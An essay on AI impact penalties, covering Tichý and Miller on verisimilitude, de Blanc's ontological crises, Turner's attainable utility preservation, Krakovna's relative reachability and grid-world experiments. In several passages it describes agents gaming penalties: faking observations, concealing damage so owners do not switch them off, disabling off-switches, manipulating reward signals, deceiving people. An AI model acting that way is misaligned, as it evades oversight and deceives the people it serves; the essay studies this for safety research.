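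Pavel Tichý replied to Miller that the two languages do not say the same thing. Two possible states of the weather are adjacent in a language if they differ in just one of its basic properties. The truth and theory A are adjacent in the first language but not in the second. If a possibility's place among its neighbours is part of what makes it that possibility, the supposed translation must have changed the meaning of the truth, theory A, or both. The two measures then do not contradict each other, because they measure distances between different things.

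This reply would have large consequences for physics, where one can formulate classical mechanics using either mass and position or mass and momentum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that people who use different concepts might no longer be able to compare their theories, unless some concepts really are better than others. The reply is even less helpful to someone building a robot, because the robot breaks only one vase whatever one thinks about propositions, and the penalty has to assign a number to that event.

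Philosophers still disagree about how much metaphysics a solution needs. In *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, Britton rejects Eric Barnes's attempt to solve the problem by considering what people know, and argues that a solution requires a substantive account of when properties are identical. Raclavský (2014) says in *A Backward Look on Miller's Linguistic-Dependence Argument against (Tichý's) Verisimilitude Counting* that we have to distinguish primary concepts from derivative ones. Miller had already said in *Not Much Has Changed. A Rejoinder to Raclavský* that an earlier paper by Raclavský didn't significantly advance the discussion.

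Armstrong and Levinstein themselves ran into the problem of natural categories. They considered letting an AI learn a general concept of low impact in one situation and apply it in another. But the AI might learn the concept "nothing happens in the first situation, and a nuclear war starts in the second", which fits everything it has learned. They compare this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour. Something is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". People can see that such concepts are artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude them.

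Miller's argument is less of a problem for an engineer than for a philosopher who wants an objective measure of scientific progress. An engineer can choose the ordinary description and see whether the robot behaves well. But the engineer can't then claim that the measured size of the change was a fact about the world, on which people with opposed values would have to agree. Two observers could agree on every fact about the room and still disagree on the size of a change, because one counts shelves and the other counts square centimetres. Measures of ability face a similar test, since designers can write a goal in terms of *e*<sub>1</sub> as easily as *d*<sub>1</sub>.

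### When the AI no longer believes in atoms

A larger problem arises when an AI replaces its model of the world with one that contains different kinds of things. For example, a penalty on the movement of atoms falls to zero if the AI's new physics has only quarks.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls the general problem an *ontological crisis*. An agent faces one when it changes its model of the world and its original goal may no longer be well defined in the new model. In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all.

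A human physicist in this position would notice that something had gone wrong, but the agent may not. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* makes a similar point about people who value warmth and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could keep valuing warmth, now understood as that motion, or stop caring about it. Both attitudes are consistent, so they can't use consistency to choose between them. Similarly, an AI whose penalty has fallen to zero is still consistent, because its penalty is well defined even though it no longer affects what the AI does.

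Yudkowsky's general distance, which would apply to any model the AI might adopt, is supposed to prevent this. For that, it needs more than a value in every model. Let *d*<sub>0</sub> be the distance in the old model and *d*<sub>1</sub> the distance in the new one, and let φ translate each new state *o* into an old state φ(*o*). For any change that both models can describe, we want

*d*<sub>1</sub>(*o*, *o*′) ≈ *d*<sub>0</sub>(φ(*o*), φ(*o*′))

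so that breaking a vase has about the same impact before and after the AI learns about quarks. It isn't enough to preserve the ranking, because the designers chose the penalty weight β to suit the old numbers. Take the robot that saves 0.02 points by breaking a vase and has a penalty of 0.1 for doing so when β is 1. If every distance in the new model is a hundred times smaller, the penalty falls to 0.001 and the robot breaks the vase. If every distance is a hundred times larger, the robot may refuse to do anything useful.

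The ordinary rules for distances don't guarantee any of this. Both ways of counting bits in the room obey all the rules that Arbital lists, yet they rank the vase and the window in opposite orders. To choose between such distances, Arbital relies only on its assumption that every model comes with an "obvious" one.

The formula above also measures only changes that the old model could describe. Suppose the AI discovers radioactivity. Two states that differ only in their level of radiation translate into the same old state, so a distance based on the translation is zero even after an enormous release of radiation. The designers could add a term for radiation to *d*<sub>1</sub>, but they would then have to decide how much radiation is as large a change as a broken vase, and an AI that made the discovery by itself would have to decide this without them.

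De Blanc tried to find the translation automatically. His agent has two models, each with a finite number of hidden states. A model gives the probability of each next state after each action, and the probability of each observation in each state. The translation φ turns a state of the new model into a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and a second function translates in the other direction. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states, so he looks for a pair of translations that let each model simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. The search minimises the total Kullback–Leibler divergence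 between the direct predictions and the translated ones.

He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end and thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the second and fourth of the new positions with the second and third of the old ones, and divided the new middle position almost equally between those two. The agent's goal therefore translates into standing at the right end of the longer corridor, as one would hope.

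The same translation could convert an impact measure from the old corridor to the new one. In the old corridor, the ends are three steps apart. If we map each of the five new positions to its expected old position, they lie at about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Moving the length of the corridor still counts as 3, although it now takes four steps, so the designers wouldn't have to reset β.

If this method worked in general, it would also protect an existing penalty against the vase-and-dust recoding. The two descriptions of the room have the same structure, so each state in one would translate to the same state in the other. An AI that began with *v* and *d*<sub>i</sub> and later switched to *v* and *e*<sub>i</sub> would still give breaking the vase a score of 1. But an AI that began with *v* and *e*<sub>i</sub> would keep giving it a score of 11, because a translation preserves the designers' first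 choice of distance, whether or not it was a good one.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and in the corridor test the search sometimes settled on worse translations. Finding a translation from atoms to quantum fields would be far harder than finding one from four positions to five.

For some changes of model, there may be no single correct way to translate the old concepts into the new model. Arbital gives the example of people who valued "heat" and counted both fireplaces and chili peppers as hot. When they learn that these involve different physical processes, they may decide to value both or change their minds about one. The designers of an impact measure that lumped two such things together would face the same decision.

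Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, since these don't change when the agent adopts a new theory about what causes them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works this way and tries to maximise the values on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we care about the agent's effects on its surroundings, and the agent might manipulate the reward signal instead. A penalty on changes in the agent's observations would share this weakness, because the robot could break the vase with its camera switched off.

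### A bonus and a crisis

Turner uses changes of ontology to argue that people don't judge impact by differences between states. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he asks readers to imagine getting a $20,000 bonus when they have no idea what anything is made of but can still go about their day. He predicts that the bonus would feel as big as it would if they knew all about atoms.

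The argument poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks our sense of impact depends directly on the details of the world's state. The rule we use to judge impact either changes when our ontology changes or stays the same. If it changes, confusion about what things are made of should make us confused about how much the bonus matters. Turner thinks the thought experiment shows that we don't become confused in this way.

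If the rule stays the same, then an ontological crisis should not change our sense of impact. Turner gives the example of people who take physics seriously and conclude for a while that love can't exist because there are only particles. He had such a crisis about two years before writing the post and remembers being unsure what was a big deal. When the crisis ended, his sense of impact returned to normal. On his account, he had temporarily lost the connection between his new picture of the world and the things he valued. He couldn't tell whether an event changed his ability to get what he wanted, because he didn't know whether there was anything to want.

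Turner accepts that the state of the world determines what we can achieve. He compares this to a calculator, whose output depends on the physical state of its circuits even though the sum isn't about circuits. He also accepts that some ontologies are too crude to be useful, such as one that treats the whole world as a single state, but any ontology that can represent what a person cares about is good enough.

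The bonus example is weaker evidence against state distance than it looks. It counts against the idea that people judge impact by their beliefs about fundamental physics, but few defenders of state distance need that idea. Someone who judges impact by changes in ordinary things, such as bank balances and houses, would also find that the bonus feels the same whatever money is made of, because the balance rises by $20,000 either way.

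The crisis Turner describes is a better argument, because a fixed rule about bank balances should give the same results even when the person using it despairs. But it shows only that our sense of impact depends on what we value. Suppose people judge events by a weighted distance between world states, with weights set by what they care about. If they no longer know what they care about, they no longer know the weights, and their sense of impact becomes uncertain. So the crisis is evidence against a state distance that ignores values, but it doesn't show whether the right alternative measures ability or uses a weighted distance. The evidence is also limited to one person's memory of his own state of mind.

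Kaj Sotala's comments on the post give a different account of what happens in a crisis. He suggests that people form concepts to help them get what they value, and can revise them when the world changes. American law once held that landowners controlled everything above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". This did no harm until aeroplanes existed. Congress then declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, partly because every transcontinental flight would otherwise have led to countless lawsuits. People had needed only two dimensions to think about owning land, and when they needed a third, they settled the question according to what would serve their other interests.

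Turner liked this but was puzzled about how it could work in a crisis of value, since people seem to ask whether a new worldview will help them fulfil their values just when those values are undefined. Sotala replied that the deepest values are probably feelings, such as being safe or loved, and that most crises don't affect them. If he is right, an experience like Turner's should be unusual, and most people who learn that love involves particles will go on caring about it without much trouble.

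### From people to machines

Even if Turner is right about people, a machine doesn't have to judge impact as people do. A smoke alarm can respond to particles in the air without understanding why fires are bad. A state-based penalty could likewise be useful if it gave large values to harmful acts and small values to harmless ones in the places where the machine works. Turner's thought experiments give no reason to think a penalty couldn't do this. The recoded room and the missing atoms are stronger evidence about machines, because they show how the calculation itself can fail.

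Turner says much the same about the scope of his theory. He notes that nobody had claimed state-based theories explain our intuitions. When riceissa asked how the theory would make an AI safer, he replied that it only describes why people find things impactful. But he thought designers who wanted a state-based measure would still need to understand what people find impactful. That seems right, because they need some way to tell whether their measure has succeeded. Daniel Filan wanted to start from examples of dangerous AI behaviour. Turner conceded that he would have taken a different approach if our intuitions about impact had been misleading, but he found them surprisingly clear. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, suspected that nobody can measure impact properly without a formal account of conscious experience. Turner thanked him for his comments but didn't respond to that point.

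One commenter, jollybard, objected that Turner had misread what happens when an ontology changes, arguing that concepts such as "cat" and "vase" don't become meaningless because people translate them into the new ontology. Turner answered that this was a big part of his point. jollybard then claimed that no change of ontology happens without a translation, so the state of the world remains well defined. Turner did not answer this claim. Perhaps a translation between two good models of the same world always exists in principle, but a machine can use it only after somebody has found it. De Blanc's corridor example shows how much work that takes even in a tiny case.

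John Wentworth's comment is more troubling for Turner, because it applies to attainable utility as well. Wentworth points out that people's goals refer to variables in their own model of the world, some of which may correspond to nothing real. For example, people who believe in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. If an AI tries to preserve how well these people expect to do, it can succeed by deceiving them into believing that many ghosts are happy. If it tries to preserve how well they can actually do, someone has to specify which real events make a non-existent ghost happier.

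Turner agreed and added the example of a person who is about to drive off a cliff without realising it. If they think for another moment, their estimate of what they can achieve will fall sharply. An AI whose goal is to keep that estimate high should therefore distract them. Turner accepted that the formal definitions of attainable utility weren't good enough for an AI to use as an explicit objective. AUP tries to avoid this problem by penalising an AI for behaviour that would catastrophically reduce people's power, so that the AI doesn't obstruct them even though it isn't trying to help them.

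## Does measuring ability remove the dependence or move it to the choice of goals?

AUP avoids the ghost problem because its auxiliary goals don't have to be anyone's real goals. Designers choose them, and the AI only estimates how well it could achieve them. But a goal has to be about something, such as vases, pixels or air pressure, so choosing the goals may bring back the dependence on description that Turner wanted to escape. This became a main point of dispute in 2019, when Turner asked other researchers for the *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*.

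### Air molecules again

Krakovna worried most about irrelevant changes, and she thought they would affect attainable utility as well as state distance. If designers drew the goals at random, she wrote, the goals "would mostly end up rewarding specific configurations of air molecules".

A small calculation supports her. Suppose a description distinguishes only between an intact vase and a broken one. A random goal gives each state a reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the robot settles in the best state it can reach. While the vase is intact, the robot can get the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. After it breaks the vase, it can get only the reward for the broken state, which averages 1/2. The average loss is 1/6, or about 0.17.

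Now suppose the description also distinguishes 1,000 arrangements of the air, and the robot can bring about any of them. The best of *n* such random numbers is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so breaking the vase reduces the attainable reward from 2,000/2,001 to 1,000/1,001, a loss of about 0.0005. The loss is small because, for almost any random goal, some arrangement of air with a broken vase gives nearly as much reward as the best one with an intact vase. If the robot can't control the air, and the air passes through every arrangement equally often, the random rewards average out and the loss is about 0.005. Designers could multiply the penalty to compensate, but this would also magnify the penalties for everything else. An act that put half the air arrangements permanently out of reach would also leave the robot with 1,000 of the 2,000 states, so it would get the same penalty as breaking the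 vase.

Turner asked whether Krakovna meant goals about the agent's actions and observations or goals about a state that the agent infers. He said the version of AUP he had proposed for the real world doesn't reward states, so different arrangements of air molecules wouldn't by themselves change what the agent does. AUP does use states in small grid worlds, but only because the agent observes the whole state.

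He had already objected that relative reachability needs an ontology and a measure of distance between states. He argued that an agent using AUP only has to predict its observations and work out how well it could steer them towards high-scoring sequences.

Krakovna wondered if this meant the agent would get the same penalty in every state. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, said it didn't, since an agent that moved into a state where it had taken over the world would get a large penalty. But he thought people could understand the main effects of AUP without thinking about states. By analogy, you can predict whether Shah is about to leave his house by checking if he has shoes on, but you need to know his plans to understand why he is leaving.

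Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, had kept returning to states in an earlier conversation with Turner. He explained that he had assumed that if AUP worked, it would be because some of the goals estimated the state of the world in roughly human terms and then rewarded parts of it. Daniel Filan said that if AUP doesn't restrict effects on the world, it shouldn't be called an impact measure, and suggested calling it an "optimisation regularisation technique". Turner answered that AUP is still meant to limit the agent's impact on us, meaning how big a deal its actions are for us.

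Shah doubted that replacing states with goals was as fundamental a change as Turner believed. He thought Turner's arguments about power would apply equally to a version of relative reachability that penalised gains as well as losses. After talking to Turner, he accepted one practical difference. Suppose a robot moves to one side of a room and none of its auxiliary goals concern its position. AUP gives no penalty, whereas relative reachability with gains included gives a small one because some states are now closer. But relative reachability could get the same benefit by comparing only selected features of states. AUP's advantage, then, comes from using goals that leave out details, and somebody still has to decide which details to omit.

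### Eleven goals for one room

We can test this in the room with a vase and ten shelves. As before, *v* is 0 while the vase is intact, *d*<sub>i</sub> is 0 while shelf *i* is clean, and *e*<sub>i</sub> is *d*<sub>i</sub> XOR *v*. All of them start at 0. The robot can break the vase now or later, but it can't mend the vase or clean a shelf. It can open the window only now, because somebody is about to lock it for good. Opening it would leave five shelves dusty, and nothing else can change the dust.

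Suppose the designers write one auxiliary goal for each variable, worth 1 if that variable is 0 at the end and 0 otherwise. The table shows the share of the eleven attainable values that each act changes, compared with doing nothing.

| Auxiliary goals | Break the vase | Open the window |
|---|---|---|
| *v* = 0 and each *d*<sub>i</sub> = 0 | 1/11 | 5/11 |
| *v* = 0 and each *e*<sub>i</sub> = 0 | 11/11 | 0/11 |
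| *v* = 0 and each *e*<sub>i</sub> = *v* | 1/11 | 5/11 |

With the ordinary variables, breaking the vase affects only the goal about the vase. With the *e*<sub>i</sub>, breaking the vase also fixes all ten other variables at 1, so the robot can no longer achieve any of the goals. Opening the window changes five of the *e*<sub>i</sub> to 1, but the robot could still return any of them to 0 by breaking the vase, so it loses no ability to achieve the goals.

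When its goals are based on the ordinary variables, attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the number of changed bits divided by eleven. If every change is permanent and there is one goal per variable, AUP reproduces the state distance it was supposed to replace.

The last row of the table translates the original goals instead of writing new ones. Shelf *i* is clean exactly when *e*<sub>i</sub> equals *v*, so "*e*<sub>i</sub> = *v*" is the old goal in the new vocabulary, and the results match those for the original goals. This holds for any reversible recoding φ. If the translated goal *r*′ gives each renamed state the reward that *r* gave it before,

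*r*′(φ(*s*)) = *r*(*s*),

then the same actions earn the same rewards, and

*V*<sub>r′</sub>(φ(*s*)) = *V*<sub>r</sub>(*s*).

So once the designers have fixed the goals, AUP gives the same penalty under either description. But if they use the description to choose the goals, a different description can lead to different goals and a different penalty. Turner is right that AUP needs no distance between states, but the list of goals can depend on the description as a distance would.

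Relative reachability does better on this test because it averages over all 2,048 possible states, which a reversible recoding only renames. If delays don't matter, breaking the vase puts one state out of reach and opening the window puts two out of reach, whichever variables the designers use. A designer could get the same invariance for AUP by drawing a random reward for every complete state, but such rewards led to the problem with air molecules.

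### The coarsest description that keeps what matters

After Shah's explanations, Krakovna worked out a condition under which a measure would be invariant. In her setup, the physical state determines what the agent observes, a state representation groups those observations into cells, and the impact measure works on the cells. She considered only representations that preserve the *true reward*, the reward that describes what people actually want. Such a representation must put physical states with different true rewards in different cells. A measure is representation-invariant, in her sense, if it gives the same values for every such representation.

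Without this requirement, she would have had to include a representation that treats every state as the same, in which any measure is zero.

Krakovna concluded that attainable utility is invariant if and only if the designers define it on the coarsest representation that preserves the true reward. Suppose people want a vase in the room but don't care whether it is green or blue. The coarsest representation omits colour, so a goal of having a vase gives both colours the same reward. Adding colour to the description later changes neither the goal nor the penalty. But if the designers start with a description that includes colour and draw rewards at random, green and blue vases will get different rewards, and the robot might get a penalty for replacing a green vase with a blue one even though nobody minds.

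Reachability has a similar problem if it is measured over single states. Suppose the only two states are an intact vase and a broken one. Breaking the vase puts half the states out of reach. If the description instead distinguishes nine arrangements of the shards, and the robot can sweep them from any arrangement into any other, breaking the vase puts only one of ten states out of reach, so the penalty falls from 1/2 to 1/10. Krakovna's remedy is to measure how easily the agent can reach *sets* of states. The designers would treat all nine arrangements as one target, "broken", and the penalty would be 1/2 again. Reachability over sets is invariant under the same condition as attainable utility, which supports Shah's view that the two methods are close.

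Turner's condition in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* is weaker. He accepts any ontology that can represent what you care about, so a description can be too coarse but not too detailed. Krakovna's condition also excludes descriptions that are too detailed. I think both can be right, because they are talking about different goals. A person who wants a vase doesn't start caring about its colour when somebody describes the room in more detail, but a random goal drawn from the more detailed description does depend on colour. Extra detail can therefore spoil a penalty based on random goals without undermining Turner's theory of why events matter to people.

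### How much of human values this requires

Taken strictly, Krakovna's condition requires designers to know most of what they hoped not to need to know about the true reward. The coarsest representation that preserves the true reward puts all states with equal reward in the same cell. Suppose an intact vase is worth 3 to the owner and each clean shelf is worth 1. A room with an intact vase and seven clean shelves is worth 10, and so is one with a broken vase and ten clean shelves. To put these two rooms in the same cell, the designers must know that an intact vase is worth exactly three clean shelves. The only thing they wouldn't need to know is which cells the owner prefers.

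The designers could settle for a finer description that records the vase and each shelf separately. The penalty would stay the same if somebody added colours or air molecules, provided that the goals ignored them. The designers need to know which distinctions matter to the owner, but not whether she wants the vase intact or broken, because they can include a goal for each. With the ordinary variables, adding all eleven opposite goals changes the shares to 1/22 for breaking the vase and 10/22 for opening the window, so the ranking stays the same.

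The designers wouldn't need to know how much each thing matters if they wanted only invariance, but they also want a sensible ranking. With one goal per variable, opening the window gets five times the penalty of breaking the vase, because the shelves have ten goals and the vase has one. If the owner would rather have five dusty shelves than a broken vase, the designers have to give the vase more than five times the weight of a shelf. To set that weight, they need rough information about how much things matter, as they did when they weighted a state distance.

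Krakovna still thought this would probably be easier than learning human values in general. The designers could choose goals that reward a broad sample of things people care about and hope that the penalty generalises to the rest. In the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Matthew Barnett argued that the sample needn't be perfect. An AI that maximises a slightly wrong goal might cause a catastrophe, but a slightly wrong auxiliary goal only affects the penalty, so it seems less likely to cause one. This argument is plausible for small errors, but it doesn't help when nearly all the goals concern air molecules.

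Filan was more pessimistic in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. He found it hard to see how an impact measure could cope with chaotic effects, such as a computer's waste heat altering the weather, unless its representation was very close to the one people use to judge how good a world is. Getting that representation might take as much human input as learning values would, and designers who had it could simply learn the values and do without the impact measure. (He called this more of an impression than a belief.)

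Work on relative reachability had shown another contributor, Vaniver, how much an ontology has to depend on values before a statistical measure on states means anything. He thought this difficulty might be useful. Researchers could ask people how different two scenarios are, rather than which is better, and train an ontology on the answers. He doubted that this would overcome the main obstacles to giving an AI human values. But it requires less than a full ranking, and people with opposed preferences might give similar answers. For example, a gardener who loves roses and one who hates them can agree that a rose is very different from bare soil.

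A later paper of Krakovna's, *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks*, suggests a more principled way to choose the auxiliary goals, which is to use the tasks that might come next. As she explained on AXRP, her reasoning was that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. A robot crossing a room shouldn't break a vase you might need for flowers at a dinner party, but breaking it wouldn't matter if nobody would ever use the room again.

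Treating the goals as possible future tasks explains what they are for, but the designers still have to say which tasks are possible and how likely each one is. In Krakovna's paper, each future task is to reach a particular goal state, and she said that the resulting penalty is the same as relative reachability in environments without randomness. So if the designers treat every state as an equally likely task, the penalty depends on how finely they describe the states. If they say that arranging flowers is a more likely task than arranging air molecules, they are using information about what people want.

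### Every computable goal

Turner's 2018 definition includes every goal that a computer could calculate, so nobody has to choose which goals to include. Both sets of goals for the room are in it, along with goals about every arrangement of dust and air. But the weight of each goal, 2<sup>−ℓ(u)</sup>, still depends on the programming language, because ℓ(u) is the length of the program that computes the goal.

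This dependence has a limit. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another, with the help of an interpreter. Let *c* be the length in bits of the longer of the two interpreters needed to translate between languages A and B. If ℓ is the length of the shortest program for a goal, then changing the language alters ℓ by at most *c*, whichever goal it is, and alters each weight by a factor of at most 2<sup>c</sup>. The penalty for an action is a weighted sum, so it obeys the same limit:

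2<sup>−c</sup> · Penalty<sub>A</sub> ≤ Penalty<sub>B</sub> ≤ 2<sup>c</sup> · Penalty<sub>A</sub>

Two actions are therefore sure to keep their order only if one penalty is more than 2<sup>2c</sup> times the other. That factor is about a million for interpreters only ten bits long, and real interpreters are far longer.

In the room, a small difference between languages can reverse a ranking. Suppose the only goals are the 21 that each require *v*, one *d*<sub>i</sub> or one *e*<sub>i</sub> to be 0 at the end. Language D has words for *v* and each *d*<sub>i</sub>, and a program in it needs five more bits to work out an *e*<sub>i</sub>. If the goals about *v* and *d*<sub>i</sub> each have weight *w*, the goals about *e*<sub>i</sub> each have weight *w*/32. Language E has words for *v* and each *e*<sub>i</sub> instead, and needs the five extra bits for a *d*<sub>i</sub>, so its goals about *d*<sub>i</sub>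 each have weight *w*/32.

In language D, breaking the vase changes the goal about *v* and the ten goals about *e*<sub>i</sub>, for a penalty of about 1.3*w*. Opening the window changes five goals about *d*<sub>i</sub>, for a penalty of 5*w*. In language E, the penalty is 11*w* for breaking the vase and 5*w*/32, or about 0.16*w*, for opening the window. Both languages include exactly the same goals, but the penalty for opening the window is nearly four times the penalty for breaking the vase in D and about one-seventieth of it in E.

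Theories of prediction also use program length to give simple hypotheses a higher starting probability. A poor choice of language does less harm there, because evidence gradually outweighs the starting probabilities. Evidence can't correct the weights in Turner's penalty in this way. The robot could not learn from observation that goals about *d*<sub>i</sub> deserve more weight than goals about *e*<sub>i</sub>, since both are well-defined and neither is a prediction.

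One could reply that nobody would choose a language like E, and that short programs in ordinary languages tend to describe ordinary things. This reply appeals to natural properties again. That appeal may well exclude *e*<sub>i</sub>, but it can't rank the vase above the dust.

### Sensors as a choice of description

Turner's other solution was to define the goals over observations, which stay the same when an AI revises its model of physics. But the sensors already describe the world in a particular way. Suppose a robot has one sensor that reports whether the vase is intact, and its designers give it one goal, to keep that sensor at 0. Breaking the vase changes how well the robot can achieve that goal, so the penalty is 1. If the designers add a dust sensor for each shelf and a goal for each reading, ten new goals in all, the penalty for the same act falls to 1/11.

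Sensors can produce a version of the artificial variables even if no designer thought of combining dust with the vase. Suppose the dust sensors are cameras pointed at the shelves through the glass vase, and each reports 0 only if its picture matches a stored picture of a clean shelf. When the vase breaks, none of the pictures match, so all eleven readings change permanently and the penalty rises to 1. If the cameras were on the other side of the table, the penalty would be 1/11.

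Because these goals are defined over observations, designers who replace a robot's sensors have to translate its goals, much as an AI does when it replaces its model of physics. Turner's use of observations excludes goals about air currents only because ordinary cameras can't detect them, so adding a sensitive enough air-speed sensor would bring those goals back. Defining goals over observations also leaves the agent free to manipulate what it sees.

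Turner knew that an agent might exploit this. In the 2018 post, he described a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and displays the right observations for it. The agent's measured abilities would stay the same while it pursued its real task without restriction. To catch such tricks, he proposed also penalising any action that doesn't make the agent's own task more achievable than doing nothing would. For example, building the device doesn't help an agent make paper clips, so a paper clip-making agent would be penalised for building it. He expected this to work if the designers divided the agent's plan into small enough steps, but he didn't prove it.

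Demski's guess about why AUP works seems correct for vases. Breaking a vase can affect a goal about observations only if the goal depends, directly or indirectly, on something that the breakage changes. If no goal does, the penalty is zero no matter how many goals the designers include.

### Abilities that nearly every goal needs

Turner had a different explanation of why AUP might work for advanced agents. He suggested that the content of the goals may hardly matter, because power is useful for almost all of them. The room supports him here. Every goal is worth 0 once the robot is off, so it loses all eleven if it switches itself off, whether the designers wrote them with *d*<sub>i</sub> or *e*<sub>i</sub>. If a person is certain to switch it off and it disables the switch, it gains all eleven. Both acts get the maximum penalty in both descriptions. (With the goals about *e*<sub>i</sub>,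 so does breaking the vase, so a bad choice of goals can still make a small accident look as serious as an escape from human control.)

If power is all that matters, designers might not need a vocabulary for describing the goals. When Krakovna raised the problem of air molecules, Turner asked whether it would arise with a single auxiliary goal that is worth 1 as long as the agent stays on. She agreed that it wouldn't, since this goal isn't random. Changing how the dust is encoded doesn't affect this goal either.

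The goal of staying switched on can even reflect some human values without any description of them. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner will switch the robot off, and breaking her vase would raise it to 21 per cent. The robot's chance of staying on falls from 99 to 79 per cent, so it gets a penalty even though nobody told it that the vase matters. Turner expected such effects to make agents avoid actions that people might disapprove of. But the penalty disappears if the owner will never find out, and Turner listed concealment among the ways an agent might reduce it.

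The survival goal is also a poor measure of power once an agent is already likely to survive. If an AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying on, taking over the world can raise that by at most 0.1 percentage points. Dividing by Turner's impact unit would magnify the change, but making the reference paper clip may not affect the agent's survival, which would make the unit zero. Turner's rule then penalises every action so heavily that the agent does nothing.

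In a comment on *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019), Turner set aside his own 2018 list of desiderata and thought Shah's three were about right: independence from human values, safety and usefulness. Shah's list doesn't include independence from the description, but a measure that depends on the description can easily fail to be independent of human values, because designers use what they know about those values to choose a good description.

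Wei Dai, another contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, pointed out that designers who rely on power alone may give up protection against lesser side effects. AUP seemed to him to aim at avoiding catastrophes, not side effects in general. Even if it succeeded, an AI that was safe only because of AUP might still do a lot of lesser damage, so he wouldn't consider it safe for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget. People would have to reserve it for work that reduces the risk of human extinction, where some damage might be worth accepting.

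## What experiments show about the choice of auxiliary goals

Most experiments on impact penalties have tested the lesser side effects that Wei Dai had in mind. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers put agents into small simulated worlds containing something fragile. Penalties on ability often protected it, even when the auxiliary goals were random. This seems to conflict with Krakovna's worry that random goals would mostly be about air molecules, so it matters how each experiment chose its goals and what its world contained.

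### Every state as a goal

Krakovna and colleagues compared three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They combined each with three baselines (the starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction), and varied the discounting and whether gains counted as well as losses. For each combination, they trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes in a small grid. They scored its behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (ideal), using a measure the agent never saw, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

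In the Box environment, the agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step. A separate hidden score represented what the designers really want. Without a penalty, the agent took the shortest path, pushed the box into the corner and got a hidden score of 0. With unreachability it also scored 0, whatever the baseline, while with relative reachability or attainable utility it scored close to 1 on every baseline. Unreachability failed because it gives the same penalty to the shortest path and to the longer route that keeps the box out of the corner. A poor choice of β can't explain the failure, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. But they chose the best β by the hidden score, which designers wouldn't have outside a test, so the successful results slightly overstate how well those penalties would work in practice.

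In the other grids, the baseline mattered more than the choice between states and goals. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it removes the dish. Relative reachability and attainable utility both made the agent take the dish away when the baseline was the starting state, for a score of 0. Both did nearly perfectly with either inaction baseline. Unreachability passed even with the starting state as baseline, but only because the belt's movement had already raised the penalty to its maximum. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

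*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows more clearly how the choice of goals can matter. Its method rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. If the only such task is to return to the starting state, the method becomes a reward for reversibility. In the grid experiments, that version failed to prevent side effects when the current task required something irreversible. Using every state as an equally likely future task prevented them, but it also made the agent interfere with events that would have made future tasks impossible. The interference stopped when tasks that would have become impossible anyway were excluded.

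### Random goals in small grids

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) generated each auxiliary goal in *Conservative Agency* by giving every state of the grid a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent normally had 30 such goals, and nobody checked whether any of them related to safety.

The experiments used five grids. Depending on the grid, the agent could wedge a crate in a corner (Options), bump into a pacing person (Damage), disable its off-switch (Correction), rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back (Offset), or block a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). The table shows which agents behaved as the designers wanted.

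| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, with the inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two rows suggest that AUP's apparent advantage over relative reachability comes from its baseline and from counting gains as well as losses. The relative reachability agent counted only losses and used the inaction baseline. When AUP counted only losses, it failed Correction too, and when it used the inaction baseline, it failed Offset. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains. The experiment therefore supports those two design choices but gives no reason to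 prefer goals over states.

In Options, five random goals were enough, which is fewer than one might expect. Turner and colleagues argued that if the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, they would have had to draw an enormous number of goals to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". They concluded that an action that reduces one ability tends to reduce many.

Probability explains part of this, even if none of the goals resembles "leave the crate alone". If an act puts half of all states permanently out of reach and delays don't matter, a random goal has an even chance of registering the loss, because its best state is as likely to be lost as not. At least one of five random goals then registers the loss with probability 1 − (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 97 per cent. If the act cuts off only a tenth of the states, the chance is 41 per cent with five goals and 96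 per cent with thirty.

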